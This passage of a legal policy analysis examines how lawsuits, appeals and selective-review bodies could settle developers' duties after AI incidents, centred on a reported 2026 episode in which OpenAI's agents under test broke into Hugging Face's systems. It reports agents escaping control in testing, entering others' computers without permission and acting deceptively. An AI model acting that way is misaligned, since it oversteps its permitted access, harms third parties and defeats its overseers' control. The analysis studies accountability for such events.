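The standard of reasonable care is vague, so lawyers use evidence of what careful companies do to show what it requires. The leading case on this evidence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Hand also decided. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast met a gale, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led a careful captain to take shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. Most tug companies did not supply receivers, but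 the court held the tugs' owners liable anyway. Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, so "courts must in the end say what is required."

Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence. This could affect one of OpenAI's responses to the criticism. After California sued, a spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If every developer loses control of agents in testing, a court might conclude that the problem is hard to prevent or, under *The T.J. Hooper*, that every developer is careless.

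Official guidance works in much the same way. An expert witness could cite the October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA to show that a careful developer would be able to shut its agents down quickly. A developer that had followed the practices could cite them in its defence. The jury would decide how much weight to give them. A plaintiff would have trouble using them against OpenAI over the July break-in, because the agencies published them three months later, but they could matter a good deal after an incident in 2027.

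Plaintiffs also use a company's own documents. Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient, died in February 2026 after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her medication. Her parents' lawsuit cites OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. Those rules set a firm limit against reproducing copyrighted text but gave less authority to guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescriptions. Courts usually treat internal rules as evidence, not as the legal standard, because otherwise a company with strict rules could be worse off than one with none.

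Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant's violation of a statute can itself establish a lack of care. In California, the violation must have caused the kind of injury that the statute was designed to prevent. Four of the coordinated ChatGPT cases rely on this doctrine, all alleging a violation of the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

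Negligence per se would rarely help someone who sued over a late incident report. The plaintiff would have to show that the delay caused the injury, and a report to California's Office of Emergency Services usually arrives after the injury has happened. A missed 24-hour warning about imminent danger would support a stronger claim.

Courts also keep some useful evidence from juries. Federal courts and most state courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. OpenAI's later improvements to its test environments could not by themselves show that the July environment was inadequate. Congress goes further for transport accidents and bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in damages suits. Moran's bill would similarly stop plaintiffs from using a developer's incident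 report against that developer.

### Lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, 80 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST wants an injunction (a court order) barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission and from certain unsafe business practices. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

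LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law because it does not own the computers that the agents entered. The law allows private plaintiffs to challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI could respond that a group like LASST explains AI risks to the public anyway.

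The unlawful practice LASST alleges is a violation of the state's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. It also relies on a law in force since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which stops a developer from arguing in its defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

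This removes one defense, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. A developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the section does not attribute an agent's knowledge to the company. A published appellate opinion on that last point could affect every developer in California, whether or not LASST won an injunction.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November, and none of its allegations has been proved. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies and withheld records from his investigation.

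Bonta brought one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He did not bring a separate claim for failing to report under SB 53, so a court could decide the whole case without explaining what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

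The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. It could instead count violations another way, such as by treating every misleading statement as one. An injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

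Other states have added the break-ins to consumer cases. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court on 28 September for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing new models without outside supervision. The motion cites the break-in at Hugging Face and an incident involving an Australian government health system, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*.

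Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe for children and the public. All eight complaints mention agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively, and Iowa's has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

News reports up to late November described no criminal charges over the break-ins. Merken and Scarcella suggest that the Justice Department could use existing fraud and cybercrime laws if it could show that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct. Florida's criminal investigation involving ChatGPT concerns the university shooting, not the break-ins.

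### Why few claims produce precedent

| Case | Event | Event to filing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 25 April 2019 | About 2 years | Verdict in August 2025; appeal pending |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 28 February 2024 | 237 days | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | 11 April 2025 | 137 days | Pending with other ChatGPT cases |
| *LASST v. OpenAI* | 11–13 July 2026 | 80 days | Pending |
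| *California v. OpenAI* | 11–13 July 2026 | 128 days | Pending |

None of these cases had produced a published appellate opinion on what an AI developer owes after an incident. The most common reason cases end without one is settlement, and only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial. A family may need the money soon, and a company may pay extra to avoid an unfavourable precedent. Tesla turned down an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million before the trial. The parties could still settle while the appeal is pending, and the appeals court would then probably never rule.

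State governments settle too. In August 2026, Meta reached an $18 billion child safety settlement that only Florida and New Mexico rejected, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. A settlement that large can change how a company behaves, but it doesn't resolve the disputed legal questions.

Arbitration keeps other cases out of court. OpenAI's consumer terms have required private arbitration for most disputes with US users, unless the user opts out. An arbitrator's decision binds only the parties and often stays confidential. Arbitration clauses matter less for victims of a break-in, who may never have agreed to the developer's terms.

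Bankruptcy can also stop a case. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the filing automatically halted lawsuits over its 2023 data breach. The largest AI developers could probably pay a large judgment, but a small company that released a dangerous model might go bankrupt before an appeal is decided.

Some victims don't know whom to sue, or that they are victims. California alleges that by the time it sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Even if a case goes ahead, judges often let companies keep technical documents confidential, so other developers may learn little from the evidence.

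After many near misses, no private party can sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as potential terrorists. The Supreme Court held that the 6,332 people whose files the agency never sent to a business could not claim damages in federal court, because the error caused them no concrete harm. The false police tip is similar because a spam filter caught it. State attorneys general can often sue without proving that anyone was injured, so they are the most likely plaintiffs after such a near miss.

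### What courts do well and badly

Courts can apply negligence or nuisance law to events that no legislator foresaw, without waiting for a legislature to define an incident. They also decide cases on detailed facts, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages that it would leave out of a short report to a regulator. State officials thought SB 53 required no report of the Hugging Face break-in, but Bonta's lawsuit could still require OpenAI to explain under oath what its staff knew.

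A court can also act quickly to protect one person. In April 2026, a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. The judge granted the request within days and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order covered only that account and set no standard for others.

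Setting a general standard takes much longer. California's lead paint litigation, which also relied on public nuisance, began in 2000. An appeals court published its main opinion in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If *California v. OpenAI* also took 17 years to reach a published opinion, the opinion would come in 2043, when the testing methods in dispute would be mostly obsolete.

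State courts can also disagree. California's courts accepted public nuisance claims against paint makers, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to a company that sold opioids. Nine state courts now face many of the same claims against OpenAI. A developer that trains one model for the whole country may end up following the strictest ruling, even if most states have rejected it.

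Another objection is that courts judge conduct after the fact. OpenAI chose its test environment before July 2026 and may not learn for years whether that choice was lawful. This unfairness is limited because negligence law considers only what a reasonable developer could have foreseen at the time, and OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks before the attack. The unfairness is greater when a company faces punitive damages under a standard that no court had applied to its technology before.

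People disagree about whether this uncertainty makes companies safer or just more timid. Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal say the *Benavides* verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that the prospect of damages encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have a financial interest in the answer. Uthmeier has, in a sense, taken both positions. He joined the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia in asking the appeals court to overturn or reduce the award against Tesla, and two months later he asked another court to restrain OpenAI.

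Courts are also better at deciding how carefully a company should act than at designing a reporting system. A damages judgment can establish that a developer should have isolated a test, but it will not create an office to receive reports or a form for submitting them. The closest courts come to creating a reporting duty is a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them. The ruling came more than six years after the patient in that case killed Tatiana Tarasoff in October 1969.

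A court could use similar reasoning to require a developer to warn a company whose network its agents have entered. This would extend the law less than *Tarasoff* did, since the developer would have created the danger itself. But *Tarasoff* left therapists unsure how serious a threat had to be and whom they should tell. In 1985, California's legislature limited their liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and let them meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

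## How do existing systems of appeal and selective review settle the law?

The Eleventh Circuit must hear Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*. If Tesla loses there, it can only ask the US Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court would probably refuse because the verdict rests mainly on Florida law. An appeal that the higher body must hear, called an appeal as of right, mainly corrects errors in individual cases. Under discretionary review, the higher body chooses its cases and can focus on questions on which lower courts need a single answer.

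The regional federal appeals courts received 41,824 cases in the year to September 2025, according to the Supreme Court of the United States' *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). The Supreme Court received 3,856 in its 2024 term, heard argument in 73 and issued 56 signed opinions. Appeals courts manage their caseload partly by deciding most cases in unpublished opinions, which give the losing party reasons but do not bind later panels.

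Five bodies show how selection works:

| Body | Who selects | Test | Time limits | What binds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Any four of the nine justices | "Compelling reasons", such as a conflict between lower courts | 90 days to petition; none for the Court's decision | The opinion binds all US courts on federal law |
| EU Court of Justice, for certain appeals | Three judges | Significance for the unity, consistency or development of EU law | About two months to appeal; selection "as soon as possible" | EU and national courts follow the Court's interpretation |
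| US Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission | Any one of its three members | Normally new legal or policy questions, or conflicts between its judges | 30 days to select a case | The decision binds the commission's judges |
| US Patent and Trademark Office | The Director | Important legal or policy issues, or serious errors | 30 days to request review | Only decisions designated as precedential bind later panels |
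| Meta's Oversight Board | A committee of board members | Difficult and significant cases that could guide policy | Usually 90 days to decide | Meta has promised to follow the ruling on the post, but not the policy advice |

### The US Supreme Court

A party asks the U.S. Supreme Court for review by filing a petition for certiorari, an order that brings a case up from a lower court. Law clerks summarize the petitions, the justices discuss a small share of them in private, and the Court rejects the rest without discussion. Under the "rule of four", a minority of four justices is enough to take a case, although deciding it requires a majority. The rule is a custom and does not appear in the Court's list of selection criteria.

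The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) lists its criteria for taking cases in Rule 10 of the rules it adopted in February. The main one is a conflict between two federal appeals courts, or between state high courts and other courts on a federal question. The Court may also take a case if a lower court contradicted Supreme Court precedent or decided an important federal question that the Court should settle but has not. It rarely takes a case just because a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a rule it had stated correctly. The criteria do not bind the justices. Mayer Brown's *Opposing Certiorari in the US Supreme Court* (1999) describes their choices as "a patterned kind of intuition".

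In the ordinary course, the Court needs most of a year after accepting a case. *Villarreal v. Texas*, on a defendant's right to talk to his lawyer during an overnight break in his testimony, took 324 days, based on the dates in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Round Up* (2026). The Court can go much faster:

| Case | Review granted | Argument | Decision | Grant to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Villarreal v. Texas* | 7 April 2025 | 6 October 2025 | 25 February 2026 | 324 days |
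| *Learning Resources v. Trump* | 9 September 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 164 days |
| *TikTok v. Garland* | 18 December 2024 | 10 January 2025 | 17 January 2025 | 30 days |

*TikTok* shows roughly how fast the Supreme Court can settle a legal question with full argument and a reasoned opinion. Congress had passed a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. The law sent any challenge straight to a federal appeals court, which saved time by skipping the trial court. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline and 268 days after President Biden signed it. But the justices kept their reasoning narrow, warning that they had had little time and that the case involved new technology. The ruling also did not guarantee enforcement, and three days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department to hold off on enforcing the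 law.

Under Rule 11, the Court can take a case before the appeals court has ruled if the case is of "such imperative public importance" that it justifies skipping that stage. The Court did this in *Learning Resources*, a toy company's challenge to the president's worldwide tariffs, and heard it together with a similar case that another appeals court had already decided.

The Supreme Court used to rarely take cases before an appeals court had ruled. *Certiorari before judgment* lists no such grants between January 2024 and September 2025, then four in about six months. In the latest, in March 2026, the Trump administration had only made emergency requests to suspend two lower-court rulings. The Court treated the requests as petitions for certiorari and scheduled argument for late April, according to Vladeck's *The Virtues and Vices of "Certiorari Before Judgment"*. In September 2026, it also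 treated an emergency request as a petition in a deportation case, *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, although an appeals court had already ruled in that case. The Court accepted the case 11 days after that ruling and set argument for December, according to RedState's *SCOTUS Hands Trump Admin Major Win, Fast-Tracks Third-Country Deportation Fight* (2026).

In all these cases the federal government was a party and a major policy was at stake. An ordinary company cannot expect the same treatment. The Court is also hearing fewer cases overall, and Buehler (2026), in *Supreme Court Caseload Hits 160-Year Low*, reported that it would hear argument in fewer cases that term than in any since the Civil War.

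### The EU Court of Justice

The EU's General Court hears most challenges to decisions by EU bodies, and the losing side can normally appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Since 1 May 2019, Article 58a of the Court's Statute has required permission for some of these appeals.

The filter first covered cases already heard by an independent board of appeal at one of four EU agencies, those for trade marks and designs, plant varieties, chemicals, and aviation safety. Someone who has lost before such a board and again in the General Court has already had two reviews, so a third adds little unless the case matters to others. *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2019/629* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) also covers boards of appeal set up later at other EU agencies, if a party must go to the board before suing. A 2024 amendment extended the filter to more of the existing boards and to disputes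 over contracts with EU bodies.

The appellant has to submit a request of no more than seven pages explaining why the appeal raises an issue that is significant for the unity, consistency or development of EU law. An appeal without this request is inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019). A chamber of three judges, led by the Court's vice-president, then decides whether to let all or part of the appeal proceed, and publishes its reasons. By contrast, the US Supreme Court usually gives no reasons for refusing a petition.

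The EU judges refuse nearly every request to appeal. A year after the filter began, the law firm Wiggin called trade mark and design appeals "a critically endangered species" and feared that important questions would never reach the Court. The first successful request came in December 2021, more than two and a half years after the filter took effect. The EU's trade mark and design office made the request, according to the order of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The General Court had let a company base the priority date of its designs on an international patent application filed more than six months earlier. The office argued that this ruling affected how EU law relates to international treaties, a question well beyond the company's designs. The Court overturned the ruling in February 2024, almost three years after it was made.

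In a later example, from the newer group of contract disputes, a former employee of an EU mission in Kosovo obtained permission for part of an appeal in April 2025. GCN Chambers' *European Court of Justice allows first ever appeal via new filtering mechanism* described this as a rare success.

The current filter would not cover decisions of the AI Office, because the office is a department of the Commission and has no independent board of appeal. A developer that the Commission fined under the AI Act could sue in the General Court, and the losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law without permission. Legislators could bring such cases under the filter by moving AI supervision to a new agency with its own board of appeal.

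Disputes about high-risk systems would take a different route, because national authorities enforce the rules for those systems. A company would challenge an authority's decision in a national court. That court can refer a question about the AI Act to the Court of Justice before ruling, and a national court of last resort generally must do so if the answer is unclear. A national judge who finds "serious incident" ambiguous can therefore get an interpretation that applies across the EU without waiting for courts in other countries to disagree.

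### US agencies that make policy by deciding cases

Agencies can also make rules this way. The leading case on when a US agency may do so is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). While the SEC was considering how to reorganize a utility holding company, some of the company's managers bought its preferred shares. No rule prohibited this, but the SEC refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders.

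The Supreme Court sent the case back in 1943 because the SEC had relied on judicial precedents that did not support its conclusion. The SEC then reached the same result based on the statute and its own experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld this second decision. It reasoned that an agency cannot foresee every problem and may need to address some of them one case at a time, so the choice between a general rule and an individual decision is mainly the agency's.

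Justice Robert Jackson dissented, objecting that the managers had lost property without breaking any existing law. The majority accepted that new standards can be unfair to the first person they affect, and told courts to weigh this against the harm of allowing conduct that defeats the statute's purpose. An agency also needs a statute that lets it decide cases. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), most of the justices agreed that an agency could not use a case to announce a rule that applied only to future parties, because that would bypass notice and comment.

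The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) makes most of its policy through cases. Its precedents bind until the board overrules them, which can happen when its membership changes. In 2026, its two Republican members followed a custom of not overruling precedent without three votes, as Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026) explains. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican. *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (Wiessner, 2026) reported that the Republicans now had enough votes to undo a series of key decisions.

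#### The safety commission

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission hears disputes between employers and OSHA, the workplace safety agency. It is independent of OSHA, so the agency that accuses an employer does not also judge the case.

1. OSHA issues a citation, and the employer has 15 working days to contest it.
2. An administrative law judge holds a hearing and writes a decision.
3. Any one of the three commissioners can direct the case for review within 30 days, as Ogletree Deakins explains. Otherwise the judge's decision becomes final.
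4. If a commissioner has directed review, the commission decides the case. This takes the votes of at least two members.
5. The losing side can appeal to a federal appeals court.

Either side can petition for review, and a commissioner can also order review without a petition, normally when a case raises a novel question or a conflict between judges. Since one vote is enough, a commissioner whose colleagues disagree can still make them address a question, which no Supreme Court justice can do alone.

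The commission's decisions bind its judges, but a judge's decision that no commissioner selects for review binds only the parties. Two employers with identical machines can therefore get different rulings from different judges. The commission's interpretations of regulations are also less secure than its findings of fact. In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court held that when the commission and the Labor Department have different but reasonable readings of an ambiguous safety regulation, courts should defer to the department.

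#### The Patent Office

Companies can challenge a patent before the Patent Office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, where three judges usually hear the case. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the office's Director must be able to review the board's final decisions, because officials who make final decisions have to answer to the president. The office also uses this review to make its decisions more consistent.

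A party can request Director Review, or the Director can start one without a request. The Director then decides separately whether the decision should bind others. By default, a decision is "routine" and binds only the parties. The Director can designate it "informative", which offers guidance, or "precedential", which binds the board in later cases. Anyone can nominate a decision for either designation. An advisory committee considers the nomination, and managers normally ask all the board's judges for comments before making a recommendation, according to USPTO's *Standard Operating Procedure 2 (Revision 11)* (2023).

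The Director can also skip that process. He decided *Magnolia Medical v. Kurin* on 14 May 2026, and the USPTO published it as precedent the same day (USPTO, 2026). But the office took 182 days to designate the July 2025 decision in *LifeVac v. DCSTAR* as precedential.

A patent case in June 2026 shows how quickly a decision can become general policy. A company then had 14 days to ask the Director of the US Patent and Trademark Office to review a decision to start a patent trial. In *Light & Wonder v. Evolution Malta*, the Director waived the deadline, reviewed the decision on his own initiative and refused the trial. IPWatchdog's *Squires Waives Deadline for Director Review Requests of Institution Decisions* (2026) reported his order, which became precedent on 22 June. A week later, the office extended the deadline to 30 days for everyone, according to *PTAB/USPTO Update* (Cavanaugh, Petruzzi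 and colleagues, 2026).

This concentration of power makes the system fast but unstable. In 2020 the office made *SharkNinja v. iRobot* precedential, after which the board usually declined to examine who was really behind a challenge to a patent. The office withdrew that status in September 2025, and a timeline from USPTO (2026) shows a series of further changes on the same subject. Law360's *What Precedential Decisions Reveal About USPTO's Direction* (2026) reports that companies and patent owners "have struggled to discern the new governing rules".

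Part of the difficulty was that the Director had announced in October 2025 that he would personally decide whether to start trials, mostly through short notices without reasons. In January 2026 the office designated 15 decisions as precedential or informative. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Designates as Precedential or Informative Fifteen AIA Decisions* says these helped to show what he considered. The public can ask the office to remove a decision's precedential status. But companies can rely on a designation only while the Director in office supports it.

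### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, which it funds through a trust, to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The board began taking cases in October 2020. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to take a case, and Meta can refer one itself. The board's selection committee looks for cases that are difficult, significant and likely to affect future policy. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals and the board had published 20 decisions. Most users who appealed got no ruling, but a decision on one post could change how Meta treated many others.

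The Oversight Board's charter requires Meta to carry out the board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law. Meta should also apply the decision to identical posts in a similar context if it has the technical means. Earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" in similar cases. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but need not accept. The board aims to decide within 90 days and can decide urgent cases in as little as 48 hours.

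The board's best-known case began when Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. On 5 May 2021, 118 days after the suspension, the board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend him but wrong to do so indefinitely, because its rules contained no such penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty its rules allowed. Within a month, Facebook set a two-year suspension and published a scale of penalties for public figures who incite unrest.

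The board settled that question quickly because only one company, Meta, had to follow the answer. For the same reason, the board depends on Meta. No regulator enforces the charter, and Meta decides which policies to write. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content and announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. The board later criticized Meta for making the changes hastily but could not reverse them.

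### Why some questions stay open

A court that waits for lower courts to disagree can leave people under conflicting rules for years. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. In 2010 the federal appeals court covering Florida and Georgia held that an employee could commit this crime by looking up records in a work database for personal reasons. In 2012 the appeals court for California and other western states held that this was not a crime if the employee was allowed to use the database. The conflict lasted more than nine years, until the Supreme Court adopted the narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021.

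Waiting lets several groups of judges consider a problem on different facts, and lets the Supreme Court see how each answer works in practice. The law professors Michael Coenen and Seth Davis argued in 2021 that these benefits are smaller than judges tend to assume. Nine years of experience with a stable technology may help, but if the technology is changing rapidly, courts that take that long may end up interpreting a rule for systems no one uses.

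The Court may also agree to hear a case and then decline to decide it. In 2024 it took up *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank*, on whether a company misleads investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when the harm has already happened. The dispute arose after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. Sixteen days after hearing argument, the Court dismissed the case in a single sentence. The lower court's ruling against Facebook stood, but there was still no national rule on what companies must tell investors after an incident.

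When the U.S. Supreme Court refuses a petition, the lower court's ruling stays in place, but the refusal does not mean the justices agree with it. Emergency orders are harder to interpret because the Court often issues them with little or no explanation and usually without oral argument, as SCOTUSblog's *Interim Docket* notes. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Court said that such orders do not finally decide the legal question but should still guide lower courts that receive similar requests, so judges may have to follow orders the Court has not explained.

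#### Bodies that cannot act

The safety commission has lacked its two-member quorum since April 2023, when it was left with only its chair, Cynthia Attwood. Nearly three dozen cases were waiting in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025). Attwood retired on 27 April 2025, and the commission had no members until Jonathan Snare took office on 3 November (OSHRC, 2025).

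Snare can select cases for review but cannot decide them alone. According to Mondaq, a case he selects stays undecided until a second member arrives, while a case he does not select becomes final after 30 days. Selection can therefore make things worse for the parties, because the loser of an unselected case can go to a federal appeals court. It can also prolong a hazard to workers, because an employer that contests a citation in good faith usually doesn't have to correct the hazard until the commission's order is final.

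The president nominated a second member, Michael Doyle, and the Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations* (2026) listed him for its session of 18 November 2026. The commission cannot decide a case until the full Senate confirms him or someone else. An earlier interruption, also with only one member, lasted from April 2019 until January 2020, according to National Law Review's *Review Commission Gains Quorum After Senate Confirmations* (2020).

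The NLRB could not issue rulings for almost a year, until two new members took office on 7 January 2026 (date from National Law Review's *White House NLRB Nominations Signal Continuity in Board Direction and Enforcement Priorities*, 2026). The Supreme Court needs six justices to decide a case. In May 2025, five of the nine withdrew from a copyright case whose defendants included a publisher of several justices' books, so the lower court's ruling stood without setting a national precedent.

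Quorums at US agencies may become less secure. The Supreme Court has upheld President Trump's dismissal of the heads of several independent agencies (Hindustan Times, *Trump nominates DOJ official to EEOC seat left vacant after Democrat's firing*), so a president can now create vacancies as well as fill them. The Senate can also keep seats empty. Leading Democrats, whose party takes control of the Senate in January 2027, have vowed not to confirm any of Trump's nominees to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). They have made no such promise about the safety commission, but Doyle's nomination will normally lapse if the Senate doesn't vote on it before the session ends.

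## How could appeal and selective review be applied to AI incidents?

An appeal system can correct a mistake only if someone appeals. A developer can appeal when officials order it to report an incident, but it has no reason to appeal when they decide it need not report. Everyone else may lack the right to appeal that decision or may never hear of it.

### Why unreported incidents rarely reach a higher body

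Suppose officials decide 40 times a year whether an incident must be reported. They require a report in ten cases and not in the other 30, and they get a tenth of each group wrong. The one developer wrongly required to report can appeal, but the three wrongly excused will not. Successful appeals would therefore only narrow the duty to report.

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission already works this way. Employers can contest a citation, but employees can contest only the time their employer has to fix the hazard. In *Cuyahoga Valley Railway v. United Transportation Union* (1985), the Labor Department withdrew a citation against a railway despite a union's objection. The Supreme Court held that the commission could not review the withdrawal.

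Federal courts are not much more open to outsiders. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should not normally review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. *FEC v. Akins* (1998) shows how a legislature can change that. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) had decided that a lobbying group did not have to disclose its finances as a political committee. Voters could challenge the decision because election law entitled them to the information and let them sue if the commission dismissed their complaint. The state frontier AI laws keep individual incident reports out of public records, so a member of the public could not claim that a missing report deprived them of information.

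Confidentiality also hides officials' decisions about which incidents are reportable. California's view of the Hugging Face break-in became public because an official discussed it at a legislative hearing, and the attack was already well known. If officials privately told a developer that an unpublicized incident was not reportable, nobody outside would know there was a decision to question.

Congress dealt with a similar problem at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance in secret. The government is usually the only party, so when the court approves a request, nobody appeals. A 2015 law made three changes:

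- The court can appoint outside experts to argue in cases that raise new or significant legal questions.
- It can send a legal question to a higher court even though nobody has appealed.
- The government must review significant opinions for release and publish as much of them as it can, or at least a summary.

In 2016, the higher court answered a question sent to it this way, about collecting the digits people dial after a phone call connects. A reviewing body for AI incidents could use all three measures.

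### Proposals for investigation boards

Most published proposals for new AI incident bodies concern investigation. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a five-member board that could subpoena evidence. The board would publish its findings, study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymized system for reporting near misses (ExecutiveGov, *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The president would appoint its members, subject to Senate confirmation (SC Media, *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*).

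Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Each investigation would need a majority vote of the board. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing incidents. The board would have no power to regulate, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

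A July 2026 bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, and the heads of NIST, CISA and the Commerce Department would choose its members. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civil nuclear power and aviation, and require an incident regime by law. That regime would start after deployment, so it could miss an attack by an unreleased model during testing. StateScoop describes a proposal that companies in Utah's AI testing programme pledge to publish their investigation findings.

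The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 by executive order, without a statute. The board investigated an intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2024. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the board had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security (2023) had drafted a law to give the board a firmer basis, but Congress did not pass it. The draft provided for up to 20 standing members, split almost evenly between federal and outside experts, and barred the use of the board's reports as evidence in damages suits. In January 2025 the department dissolved the board by memo while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into telecoms networks.

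Markey's party won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the incoming majority as eager to investigate technology companies. Even so, neither Markey's board nor the ROOT CAUSE board would have regulatory powers, so neither could rule that a developer had broken a duty to report.

One body could both investigate AI incidents and hear appeals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. But the conflict Wei and Heim found between learning and accountability is a reason to separate the two jobs, because engineers may speak less freely to investigators whose colleagues will later decide whether their employer broke the law.

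### One question under three designs

The designs compared here are hypothetical and appear in none of the bills above. The question used to compare them is whether a developer must report a break-in by AI agents it is testing if nobody dies or is injured.

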